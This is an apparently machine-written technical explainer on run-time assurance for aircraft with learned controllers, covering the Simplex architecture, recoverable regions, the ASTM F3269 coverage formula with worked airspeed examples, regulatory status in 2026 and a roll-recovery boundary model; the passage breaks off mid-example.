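# Safe Operating Boundaries and Run-Time Assurance Coverage for Aircraft with Learned Controllers

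## Flight envelopes, learned controllers and run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is a way to keep an aircraft safe while a controller that nobody has fully verified is flying it. A separate monitor watches the aircraft in flight, and a simpler, verified recovery controller takes over when the unverified controller brings the aircraft too close to danger. The idea predates the current interest in machine learning, but machine learning is a large part of why engineers now want it. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from machine learning and that nobody has verified to aviation standards. It may fly very well and still fail to satisfy design-time assurance, the procedures aviation normally uses to establish before flight that software is correct. Run-time assurance instead requires evidence that the monitor will act early enough and that the recovery controller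 can then keep the aircraft safe.

How early is early enough depends on where the aircraft is, how it is moving and what it can still do about it.

### State, load factor and envelope

The state of an aircraft is the set of numbers needed to predict its motion, given the control inputs and the air around it. It usually includes position, altitude, speed, attitude (the angles of pitch, bank and heading) and the rates at which those angles change. Engineers write these numbers as a vector, x, and treat each possible state as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Altitude and speed alone are a poor guide to danger. An aircraft at 300 metres with its wings level is in much less danger than one at the same altitude and speed that is upside down with its nose dropping.

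Load factor is the lift on an aircraft divided by its weight. In straight and level flight it is 1. In a steady level turn it equals one divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so at a 60-degree bank it is 2 and the crew feel twice their normal weight. The extra lift strains the structure and raises the stall speed, by about 41 per cent at 60 degrees.

Pilots and engineers use "envelope" to mean several things. Most often they mean the aircraft's aerodynamic and structural limits, which are the speeds, angles and load factors beyond which it stalls, departs from control or breaks. Certification rules set numerical limits on behaviour near this envelope. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* describes one for small aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration accepted in November 2026. When a single-engine aeroplane not meant for aerobatics stalls and recovers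 below 25,000 feet, normal control inputs must be able to keep roll and heading change within 20 degrees.

An operation can have an envelope too. A geofence is a boundary on a map that a drone must not cross, and a formation flight may have a minimum separation between aircraft. Violating these limits does not in itself damage the aircraft, but people set them because of the hazards beyond them. Run-time assurance treats physical and operational limits alike, and both count here as safety limits.

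The remaining sense is the least familiar and the most important for what follows. It is the recoverable region, the set of states from which a particular recovery controller can still keep the aircraft within its safety limits. The Boeing 777 provides an example that involves no machine learning. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes the aircraft as having a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope in which the secondary controller is stable. A different secondary controller would have a different envelope.

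### Why neural networks resist conventional software assurance

Conventional assurance starts from requirements. NASA's Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes how engineers refine each requirement into an "actionable specification", a statement precise enough to check, then into program logic and then into code, and show at every step how the result traces back to the original requirement. Tests confirm that the software meets the requirements. A second measurement, structural coverage, shows how much of the code those tests exercised. (Coverage has another meaning in run-time assurance: the operating points at which both an adequate monitor and an adequate recovery controller exist.)

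For the most critical airborne software, the DO-178C guidelines call for modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must invoke every entry and exit point, drive every decision to each of its outcomes, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a warning that sounds if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, three tests are enough: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Measuring coverage is useful because code that no requirement-based test reaches may do something that no requirement specifies.

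A neural network breaks this chain at both ends. Its code is a short routine of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds that runs in much the same way for every input. A handful of tests can exercise nearly all of that code and reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on the weights, the thousands or millions of numbers that an optimisation algorithm adjusted to fit examples. Some researchers instead count the artificial neurons that the tests activate, but Goodloe considers this kind of coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful. The individual weights also don't correspond to requirements, and the slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft aviation standard for machine learning, list that missing link among the gaps in current certification.

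Testing alone would take too long to show that a finished network is safe enough for commercial aviation, which requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable". Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, put this at one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Mathematical proof doesn't require those flight hours, but Goodloe found that the available techniques worked on small examples and were hard to scale up.

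The first issue of the draft standard covers only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and excludes systems that keep learning in service. It goes no higher than development assurance level C, the middle of a five-level scale on which A is the most critical. Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a reward signal, is left for a second issue. SAE and EUROCAE had aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026, but in November *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, still described it as in development. The European regulator, EASA, has released for comment a concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning.

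The missing specification is the deepest of these problems, and it varies the most from task to task. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird for a network that classifies pictures of birds, and there is no good answer. Flight control is more hopeful. Although nobody can write down the right control deflection for every moment of a flight, it is easy to specify that the aircraft must stay inside a geofence, and a computer can check that during flight. Run-time assurance depends on the aircraft having a usable specification even when its controller has none.

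### The Simplex architecture

The standard way to exploit it is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to make software upgrades safer. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories and defence systems whose owners were afraid to upgrade their software. The usual protection, having several computers vote on each output, did not help, because the old computers would outvote an upgraded minority, and a bug in an upgraded majority could bring down the whole system. Simplex instead keeps a trusted controller beside the new one and judges the new one by what happens to the equipment. In one demonstration, the team invited the audience to insert bugs into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh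 and colleagues, 1998) applies the scheme to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and the 2008 paper illustrates it with sorting. In the example, a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been verified. The system runs the fast program, checks its output with a verified test, and falls back on the slow program if the answer is wrong or late. The result is always correct and usually quick. Flight control lacks such a test, because there is often no way to establish that an individual command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the command's consequence instead, and to accept a command of unknown quality as long as it leaves the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can handle.

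In an aircraft, the learned controller and the recovery controller each produce a command. The monitor selects one based on the aircraft's state, and a switch passes it to the control surfaces. Other designs adjust the learned controller's command slightly instead of replacing it, such as by using control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that rule out unsafe commands.

The scheme does not depend on what produces the first command. One of Sha's examples of an unverifiable component is a hospital patient pressing a button for more morphine. Evidence from systems that supervise human pilots or ordinary autopilots therefore applies to learned controllers, though only up to a point. The recoverable region carries over because it depends on the aircraft, its limits and the recovery controller. How often the monitor had to act is a poor guide, because pilots keep away from the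 ground by habit and training, while a learned controller may routinely fly close to a limit or reach states that no pilot would. Hobbs and colleagues regard run-time assurance as a supplement to some confidence in the primary controller, not a substitute for it.

### Safe now and already lost

Hobbs and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. No controller can prevent the crash, because even with good brakes on a dry road, slowing at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 125 metres to stop. But a monitor that checked only the limit "do not touch the wall" would report no problem, because the car has not hit anything yet.

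At speed v, distance d from the wall and maximum deceleration a, the car can stop in time only if d is at least v²/(2a). Among the states within the limits, only those that meet this condition are recoverable. A third set is needed because monitors and brakes take time to act. For an aircraft, the three sets are as follows.

**S, the states within the safety limits.** Each limit i has a function φᵢ(x) that is zero at the limit and positive on the permitted side. For a 30-metre separation rule, φ is the distance between the two aircraft minus 30. Then

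S = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}.

**R, the recoverable region.** Write x_R(t; x) for the state that the aircraft reaches if the recovery controller takes over in state x and flies for a time t. Then

R = {x : x_R(t; x) is in S for all t ≥ 0}.

R is an invariant set under the recovery controller: an aircraft that starts inside it never leaves while that controller is flying.

**T** is the set of states inside the trigger threshold, where the learned controller is allowed to keep control. T must be small enough that, from any state in it, nothing the learned controller does before the recovery controller takes effect can carry the aircraft out of R.

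The sets nest, T ⊆ R ⊆ S. For a car moving at 20 metres per second, with the same brakes and a delay of half a second before they bite, they come out like this:

| Set | Condition | Distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| S | has not hit the wall | more than 0 m |
| R | can still stop | at least 25 m |
| T | can still stop after the delay | at least 35 m |

The last row assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the driver could accelerate in that half second, the threshold would have to move further out.

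R has a one-line formula for a car but is much harder to find for an aircraft. Engineers may calculate the boundary of R before flight and store it, for example by reachability computation, which finds every state a system can reach. Or the monitor may simulate the recovery manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight and check that each simulated path stays within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the stored boundary becomes intractable to compute for complex aircraft, and that the simulated path becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

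### One intervention, from detection to handback

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, gives the example of a drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. An unverified controller, which could be following an AI-generated path, flies the drone within an inner circle. A warning ring surrounds that circle, and everything beyond the ring is a no-fly area.

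Suppose the drone heads straight outwards at 20 metres per second, and the monitor checks its position every half second. If the drone crosses the edge of the inner circle just after a check, it may travel 10 metres into the ring before the monitor detects it. The switch then hands control to the recovery controller, which begins a turn. If the tightest turn has a radius of 50 metres, the drone keeps moving outwards for roughly another 50 metres before it starts to come back. The ring therefore has to be a little over 60 metres wide, plus a margin for wind and errors in the measured position. If the ring were only 40 metres wide, the drone could enter the no-fly area even if the recovery controller worked perfectly.

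The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched system, the learned controller regains control as soon as the drone is back across the line. If it immediately steers outwards again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators and makes the flight rough. A latched system returns control only after a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time on the recovery path or a human operator's approval. In another example from Slagel and colleagues, a drone moves sideways to avoid oncoming traffic, and its original controller may resume once the other aircraft is a set distance behind.

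Slagel and colleagues used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that such a system always stays within its safety limits under certain conditions. The aircraft must start within its limits and inside either the trigger threshold or the recoverable region. Between two checks by the monitor, the unverified controller must be unable to break a limit or leave the aircraft beyond recovery. From any recoverable state, the recovery controller must keep the aircraft within its limits for as long as it flies. When it hands control back, the aircraft must be inside the threshold.

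The proof treats the unverified controller as a black box but assumes that its behavior is bounded. In the drone example, the bound is a maximum speed. Such a bound is much easier to defend when it comes from the engine, control surfaces and aerodynamics than when it comes from observing a network's past behavior, because retraining can change how the network behaves but not the airframe's top speed.

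### Intervening too late and intervening needlessly

A monitor can fail by acting after the aircraft has left the recoverable region or by not acting at all. It can also act when the aircraft is in no danger, which engineers call a nuisance activation. Moving the trigger threshold to reduce late or missed activations tends to increase nuisance activations, and vice versa.

The car example shows how easily the conflict arises. A threshold of 35 metres is right for a dry road. On a wet road, where the same car slows at only 4 metres per second squared, the monitor applies the brakes at 35 metres, they take effect at 25, and the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. Setting the threshold for the wet road moves it out to 60 metres. The monitor then takes over unnecessarily on a dry road from a driver who plans to brake at 45 metres and would have stopped comfortably. Both problems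 arise because the designer had to choose one threshold without knowing which road the car would be on, not because of any fault in the driver or the brakes.

The choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift door, which should almost never miss a person standing in the way but can occasionally reopen when nobody is there. In aircraft, false alarms are seldom so harmless. An unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the flight, and it may create a new danger if the aircraft climbs away from terrain into the path of other traffic. If the crew can switch the system off, enough false alarms will lead them to do so, leaving the aircraft without its protection.

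Better engineering can ease the conflict. If the monitor checks more often, or the model of the aircraft is more accurate, the threshold can sit closer to the edge of the recoverable region. A more capable recovery controller enlarges the region itself, which gives the learned controller more room before an intervention is needed. But a more capable recovery controller is usually more complicated, which weakens the case for trusting it because that case depended on the controller being simple enough to verify.

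## How the ASTM F3269 standard defines and calculates coverage

A designer can use several simple recovery controllers, each verified for part of the flight, instead of one that works everywhere. The simple controllers may be easier to trust, but someone then has to work out where they protect the aircraft as a group. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call F3269, contains a procedure for this. It is an industry standard from a committee on unmanned aircraft.

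The committee published the first edition in 2017 and added the coverage procedure in the current edition, published in November 2021. The standard's term for the unverified controller is "complex function", which covers anything that has not been through accepted aviation design assurance, such as a learned controller or an off-the-shelf autopilot. A human can also be the complex function, as the pilot is in the standard's example of ground collision avoidance. Two of the other examples involve learned controllers: an autopilot that uses machine learning, and a neural network that adapts the flight control of an unmanned aircraft.

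The "larger system" is whatever the complex function belongs to. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and three colleagues, all of whom worked on the revision, explains that this may be the entire aircraft or only its propulsion system.

### The coverage formula

The calculation begins with D_LS, the set of all operating points at which the designer expects the larger system to operate. An operating point may be a single number, such as airspeed, or a combination of several. Nagarajan and colleagues let the designer choose the dimensions and mention speed, control authority and sensor range as possibilities.

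For each recovery function i, the designer computes a set D_RFi. It contains the points at which design-time assurance can establish that the function keeps the larger system safe, or takes over the complex function's job, or both. For each monitor j, the set D_Mj contains the points at which design-time assurance can establish that the monitor detects misbehaviour. Coverage is then

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

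One union (∪) contains every point where at least one recovery function works, and the other contains every point where at least one monitor works. The intersection (∩) contains the points in both.

The monitors and recovery functions therefore still need conventional verification, instead of the learned controller. If the learned controller's job would normally call for level A software, the most critical level, Nagarajan and colleagues require level A for these components.

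D_LS does not appear in the formula. Designers use it to find gaps in coverage. At any point in D_LS but outside D_RTA, the designer expects the aircraft to fly but the protection is incomplete. ASTM first says that a designer "may" use the procedure, but requirement RTAS-005 makes it compulsory. RTAS-006 also requires the designer to ensure that the run-time assurance system operates only within the computed coverage.

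### A worked example with airspeed

Suppose the designer of a small unmanned aeroplane expects its learned controller to fly at 40 to 120 knots. Recovery function A works from 40 to 70 knots and recovery function B from 55 to 110. Monitor P works from 50 to 80 knots and monitor Q from 90 to 115.

Together, the recovery functions work from 40 to 110 knots. The monitors work from 50 to 80 and from 90 to 115 knots. Coverage is the overlap, 50–80 and 90–110 knots, or 50 of the 80 knots the designer wanted. ASTM expressly allows coverage to be split in this way.

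| Gap (knots) | Monitor | Recovery function | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 | none | A | a monitor |
| 80–90 | none | B | a monitor |
| 110–115 | Q | none | a recovery function |
| 115–120 | none | none | both |

Nagarajan and colleagues give the designer only two options for each gap: develop what is missing or forbid operation there. Forbidding flight above 110 knots only lowers the aeroplane's top speed. Forbidding the learned controller to fly below 50 knots is more awkward if the aeroplane lands at 45 knots, because a verified controller or a human pilot then has to land it.

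The middle gap, from 80 to 90 knots, is the most troublesome because the aeroplane must pass through it to get from the covered speeds on one side to those on the other. If the designer forbids the speeds in the gap, the learned controller must either stay on one side for the whole flight or hand control to a verified controller at each crossing. A monitor for those ten knots would be much more useful than another ten knots of coverage at the top.

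### Bounds, threshold and timing

The designer sets two boundaries inside the coverage. RTAS-007 requires "predefined bounds" that keep the larger system in a safe state. These are the safety limits that define the set S, and ASTM counts any violation of them as a failure of the run-time assurance system. RTAS-008 requires a trigger threshold, beyond which the monitor activates a recovery function that keeps the aircraft within the bounds.

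The required distance between the threshold and the bounds depends mostly on time. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), which marks the changes between the two editions, includes the 2017 breakdown of the delays. Input delay comes from the sensors and the component that checks their data. Decision delay comes from the monitor and the switch. The recovery function adds its own delay. The response time is the sum of these three delays. The recovery time is the response time plus the time for the aircraft's physical response and, where a person is involved, human reaction time.

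The current edition dropped these names but kept the concepts. RTAS-003 requires the designer to quantify the effect of every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery. RTAS-008 lists what may happen during that time: the monitor determines that the aircraft has crossed the threshold, selects a recovery function, initialises it and switches to it. The function may then perform the recovery and, when possible, bring the aircraft back inside the threshold.

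This example uses invented figures for the aeroplane above and treats the bounds as the edges of the coverage. Input takes 0.2 seconds, the decision 0.3 and the recovery function's first command another 0.3. If the learned controller can accelerate the aeroplane by at most 3 knots per second, the aeroplane gains up to 2.4 knots in those 0.8 seconds. It gains up to another 3 knots if the recovery function then takes 2 seconds to reduce the acceleration steadily to zero. The threshold therefore has to be at least 5.4 knots below the 80-knot bound, or 6 with a small margin.

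If the aeroplane can lose speed as fast as it gains it, the same 6-knot margin applies at all four edges. The learned controller may then fly at 56–74 and 96–104 knots, which is 26 of the 50 knots in the coverage. A coverage figure alone can therefore overstate the usable range by almost a factor of two.

Fixed bounds may also not be enough. An aeroplane that stalls at 45 knots in level flight stalls at about 64 in a 60-degree banked turn, so a lower bound of 50 knots would not prevent a stall in that turn. ASTM allows bounds and thresholds to change during flight, but warns that continual recalculation can make them imprecise and that they may need an extra safety margin.

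### The four scenarios

The area inside the threshold is the nominal region, where the learned controller flies. The recovery region lies between the threshold and the bounds. Despite the similar name, it differs from the recoverable region R. The speeding car two feet from the wall would be in ASTM's recovery region but not in R.

The standard describes four scenarios, each beginning with the learned controller flying the aeroplane in the nominal region. In scenario (a), the aeroplane stays there, between 56 and 74 knots, and the learned controller keeps control throughout. In (b), the aeroplane accelerates past 74 knots, a recovery function slows it down, and the learned controller resumes once its output is acceptable again.

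In (c), the recovery function cannot return the aeroplane to the nominal region but holds it at, for example, 76 knots. Scenario (c) also covers a learned controller that keeps commanding too much thrust and therefore does not regain control. The aeroplane remains safe in both cases. In (d), the aeroplane exceeds 80 knots despite the recovery function, and the run-time assurance system has failed.

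Scenario (c) makes the designer's task easier because ASTM requires a recovery function to keep the system within its bounds but only recommends that it return the system to the nominal region. However, an aeroplane in scenario (c) may have to complete its flight under a controller designed for emergencies.

### Can the monitor call a recovery function that works?

At 52 knots, monitor P and recovery function A work, but recovery function B does not. The formula counts this speed as covered. But if the engineers built P to call only B, P would detect the problem correctly and then hand control of the aeroplane to a function that nobody has verified at that speed.

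The formula has no term for which monitor can call which recovery function. By the ordinary algebra of sets, it gives the same answer as taking every possible pair of a monitor and a recovery function, finding the points where both work, and merging the results. So it assumes that every monitor can call every recovery function. A stricter version would merge only the pairs that the engineers have actually connected:

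D_paired = the union of D_Mj ∩ D_RFi over all pairs in which monitor j can call recovery function i.

If both monitors call only B, the stricter version gives 55–80 and 90–110 knots. If P calls only A and Q calls only B, it gives 50–70 and 90–110 knots. It includes the full 50–80 knot range only if P can choose between A and B and chooses correctly.

The definition of a monitor's set does not refer to any recovery function, but whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long the recovery takes.

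Other parts of the standard cover much of this. ASTM requires the monitor to select a "suitable" recovery function, one that keeps the aircraft within its bounds, and to have a priority scheme when there are several. A function counts as available only if it is operational and applicable. Nagarajan and colleagues ask more explicitly that every operating point have a monitor that can detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function.

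An aeroplane that met all these requirements would not have the problem at 52 knots. But the coverage calculation alone would not show that it met them, because a designer could calculate coverage correctly and still have wired P to the wrong function. Anyone reviewing the calculation therefore also needs to see the selection logic.

A single coverage result is also not enough because recovery functions can fail in flight, and the formula counts only those that are available. If B fails, coverage shrinks to 50–70 knots, and an aeroplane flying at 100 knots has no verified recovery. ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system detects and handles component failures. Repeating the calculation with each function removed in turn would show which failures leave the aeroplane without a verified recovery.

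### Covered points and flight paths

A calculation that uses only airspeed gives the same result for an aeroplane holding a steady 79 knots and one at 79 knots that is gaining 3 knots per second. Only the accelerating aeroplane leaves the coverage, and it does so in a third of a second. The designer can add acceleration, bank angle and altitude as further dimensions, but each one makes the sets harder to compute.

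ASTM's wording leaves unclear what it means for a recovery function to work at a point, and adding dimensions would not settle this. Suppose function A takes over at 68 knots with the nose too high. It lowers the nose, and the speed builds to 74 knots before the aeroplane levels out. On one reading, 68 knots belongs in A's set because a recovery that starts there ends safely. The set is then a recoverable region, like R. On another reading, the set contains the speeds at which A controls the aeroplane properly while it is flying at them, and A leaves its own set at 70 knots, in the middle of the manoeuvre. Both readings fit the wording, but only the first protects the aeroplane for the whole recovery.

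The gap between 80 and 90 knots also causes a problem during recovery. If B takes over at 78 knots and its manoeuvre carries the aeroplane to 84, B still works but neither monitor does. No verified component can then determine when to give control back or whether to change to another recovery function.

The requirements on operation do concern flight paths. The designer must ensure that the system is used only within its coverage and that each recovery function keeps it within bounds. ASTM also recommends estimating whether and when the aircraft might leave the nominal region, even while it is still inside, and using the estimate to set margins. The standard provides no way to demonstrate any of this. The conditions that Slagel and colleagues proved sufficient are closer to what a designer needs, because they limit how far the aircraft can get between checks.

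### What the standard leaves to the designer

The largest omission is that ASTM tells the designer to compute each set but gives no method. The designer could use simulation, flight tests or mathematical proof, which provide very different kinds of evidence. The coverage procedure also does not specify how closely to space the points, how much wind to assume or how much confidence to require. Two teams could therefore report different coverage for the same aeroplane without either making a mistake.

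Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the revision of F3269 deliberately concentrated on high-level requirements and that the group regarded implementation as outside its task. For the mathematics of safe and unsafe boundaries, they refer readers to a 2013 study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They also leave the size of the safety margins to the applicant. That is reasonable for a standard meant for everything from a geofenced drone to an engine controller, but it means that a reviewer can learn little from a coverage claim until the designer explains how the team obtained it.

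The designer also has to choose a way to prevent rapid switching between controllers and an acceptable rate of false alarms, which ASTM recommends writing into the specification.

Human pilots fit the scheme least well. The standard allows a person to act as a recovery function, and the formula would then need the set of points from which design-time assurance shows that the person will recover the aircraft. But in the ground collision example, ASTM classes the pilot as an unassured function, reasoning that a licence does not fully address the ways people fail. The standard gives no method for calculating a pilot's set. In the machine-learning autopilot example that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the pilot is a second backup behind an automatic recovery function, so coverage need not depend on the pilot.

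### Coverage and the operational design domain

European guidance on machine learning uses operational domains, which are easy to mistake for coverage. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to define an operational domain, the conditions under which the whole system is designed to function, including weather and geography. For the part of the system containing the machine-learning model, the applicant refines this into a more detailed operational design domain. Developers use it to select and prepare training data, and later to monitor the data the model receives in service.

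Both domains can include dependencies between quantities. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses the example of an aircraft's flight envelope. The speeds at which an aircraft can fly change with altitude, so separate ranges for speed and altitude would include combinations that it cannot fly. A domain's level of detail depends on the method used to define it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a new method to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and the resulting domain is more detailed than earlier ones for the same task.

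EASA's operational domain is similar to D_LS, the set of points where the designer expects the system to operate. The operational design domain, where the learned component should work, can be larger or smaller than the covered region, where the aircraft has protection if that component doesn't work.

Suppose the learned controller in the airspeed example has an operational design domain of 60–100 knots. From 80 to 90 knots, it has suitable training but no monitor. From 50 to 60 and from 100 to 110 knots, it has a monitor and a recovery function but no suitable training, so it may fly badly and need frequent recoveries. ASTM advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function, and the 2017 edition treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign of a poor function. A cautious designer would let the learned controller fly only where its design domain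 overlaps the run-time assurance coverage, at 60–80 and 90–100 knots, and would then narrow those ranges by the margin for the trigger threshold.

### Civil regulators in late 2026

ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, but following an industry standard is not enough to get an aircraft approved. A regulator must also accept the standard as a means of complying with its rules, or accept the designer's use of it on a particular project. An FAA software specialist co-wrote the 2021 paper and contributed its machine-learning autopilot example. This shows interest within the agency but is well short of acceptance by it.

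The FAA is taking a gradual approach. In slides on its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in operation, and commits to using existing regulation as far as possible. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), the source of the stall limit quoted earlier, took effect on 18 November. The agency intends it for traditional small aeroplanes. Novel designs need an evaluation and perhaps modified means of compliance, and an aeroplane with a learned controller would presumably count as novel.

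*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, assesses run-time assurance among other techniques and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) helps designers describe how a pilot and an aircraft divide their tasks, but a note in its scope rules it out as a means of compliance, so it will not fill the need for new standards.

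EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard for machine learning as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, six months later than the earlier target. The page also gives a target of June 2027 for a separate report on what the standard would need to deal with reinforcement learning.

EASA has published the most, though none of it is final. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA released the third issue of its concept paper, also as a proposal, and took comments until 12 August. EASA extended the paper to cover reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent.

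In the March 2024 issue, EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning only in components below assurance levels A and B, and that developers should not reduce the level of any item inside a machine-learning component. Aviation practice sometimes allows such a reduction when independent equipment guards against an item's failure, as a verified monitor and recovery controller do. On a plain reading of the guidance, even complete coverage would not justify a lower assurance level for a learned controller. EASA said it would revisit the limit once it had more experience with machine learning.

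## Recoverable bank angles for a small-aircraft autopilot

The ASTM standard lets a human pilot act as a recovery function but gives no way to calculate where a pilot can recover the aircraft. In *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance*, Skoog and Hook (2019) attempted that calculation for one axis of flight and an idealised pilot. Skoog was at NASA and Hook at the University of Tulsa, and the FAA sponsored the work. Their unverified component is a low-cost conventional autopilot without machine learning. The FAA published the study in 2019, but it describes the project as of about 2015, since it refers to tests in late 2015 as still to come.

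The accident record of small private aircraft motivated the work. From 2001 to 2010, their occupants were more than 11 times as likely to die per mile as people travelling by car. Loss of control caused over 40 per cent of the fatal accidents, and even an autopilot that only keeps the wings level could prevent many of those. But a basic two-axis autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, sometimes more than the aircraft was worth, and certification accounted for much of the price. Skoog and Hook wanted to let owners fit a cheap uncertified autopilot, with full certification only for the equipment that protects against its errors.

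### The Outer Loop Integrity Verifier

In this arrangement, called the Outer Loop Integrity Verifier (OLIV), a certified monitor checks the sensor data going into the autopilot and the commands coming out. If the autopilot is steering the aircraft towards an unsafe or unrecoverable state, the monitor disconnects it and the pilot takes over. Flight tests of AI-flown fighters use a safety pilot in much the same role.

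Skoog and Hook outline a safety case in four steps. The pilot is responsible for the aircraft, as the pilot's training and licence demonstrate. Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and can disengage it at any time. The autopilot must not operate where the aircraft is unsafe or uncontrollable. The monitor must disengage the autopilot early enough for the pilot to keep the aircraft out of that region.

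The first step treats the pilot's licence as certification, but ASTM's ground collision example classes the pilot as an unassured function. The last step carries most of the risk, because it needs evidence that the pilot will have time to react. In an earlier paper on the same concept, *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) accept that the pilot may not always be able to recover the aircraft when the autopilot fails. In that case they want another safeguard, such as a parachute.

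NASA tested the idea on a small drone. The team deliberately fed the autopilot unreliable position data that would eventually have sent the drone out of control. The monitor compared each position with the previous one and switched control to a human pilot if the jump exceeded a preset limit. The switching worked, but the monitor tripped several times on every flight, and at times it was unclear whether the autopilot or the pilot was flying. The team also tried delaying the pilot's alert about a switch. They concluded that the alert should be prompt and aggressive, and that test aircraft need thorough instrumentation of the monitor.

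These flights tested the hand-over but provided little evidence about where it has to happen. The monitor checked for bad data, which a jump in position can reveal at any bank angle. Finding the edge of the recoverable region requires a model of how the aircraft moves.

### The closed-form boundary

The University of Tulsa built a model of an aircraft whose autopilot controls only roll. The state is two numbers, the bank angle φ in degrees and the roll rate p in degrees per second. (This φ is unrelated to the φᵢ used earlier for safety limits.) They change as follows:

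dφ/dt = p

dp/dt = u + L_p p, with L_p = −2 per second.

The control input u is the roll acceleration that the controls would produce by themselves, anywhere from −90 to 90 degrees per second squared. The other term is roll damping, the air's resistance to rolling. At a roll rate of 45 degrees per second, damping cancels full control, so the autopilot cannot roll the aircraft any faster. The safety limit is a bank of 90 degrees in either direction, which Skoog and Hook admit is somewhat arbitrary.

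Suppose a recovery starts at bank angle φ₀ and roll rate p₀, with a constant control input opposing the roll. The bank angle keeps growing until the roll rate reaches zero, at time

t* = (1/L_p) ln[u / (u + L_p p₀)].

Putting that time into the solution for the bank angle gives the peak:

φ* = φ₀ − p₀/L_p − (u/L_p²) ln[u / (u + L_p p₀)].

The monitor has to disconnect the autopilot before φ* reaches 90 degrees. It can check this by evaluating a single formula, without a stored table or a simulated manoeuvre. The formula only matters when the aircraft is rolling away from wings level, since rolling toward wings level already reduces the bank.

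Skoog and Hook apply it to three kinds of pilot. The first does nothing, so u is zero and damping alone stops the roll. The second applies full opposite control immediately. The third also applies full opposite control, but only after a reaction time t_r, during which the controls stay centred. For a roll to the right, one rearranged formula covers all three:

φ_max = 90 − p₀/2 + 22.5 ln(1 + p₀e^(−2t_r)/45).

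Here φ_max is the greatest bank angle at which the pilot can take over and stay within the limit. Setting t_r to zero gives immediate recovery. As t_r grows without limit, the logarithm vanishes and leaves the no-recovery boundary, 90 − p₀/2. For the delayed case, Skoog and Hook chose half a second purely for demonstration. The formula then gives these boundaries:

| Roll rate | No recovery | Recovery after 0.5 s | Immediate recovery |
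|---|---|---|---|
| 15°/s | 82.5° | 85.1° | 89.0° |
| 30°/s | 75.0° | 79.9° | 86.5° |
| 45°/s | 67.5° | 74.5° | 83.1° |

(The caption to Skoog and Hook's own comparison plot has the order backwards and calls the immediate-recovery boundary the innermost.)

At a roll rate of 45 degrees per second, a perfect pilot adds 15.6 degrees to the recoverable range, but a half-second delay removes more than half of that gain. After a three-second delay, the pilot adds less than a tenth of a degree because the aircraft has almost stopped rolling by itself. In this model, then, the roll stops mostly because the autopilot is disconnected. A designer who doubts the pilot's reactions can use the no-recovery boundary and give up at most about 16 degrees of bank.

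### When the autopilot is still rolling the aircraft

That result depends on the controls being centred during the delay, but a faulty autopilot may hold them hard over until something disconnects it.

In an invented example that ignores damping to keep the arithmetic simple, an aircraft has a bank limit of 60 degrees and is rolling towards it at 20 degrees per second. The recovery can slow the roll at 40 degrees per second squared.

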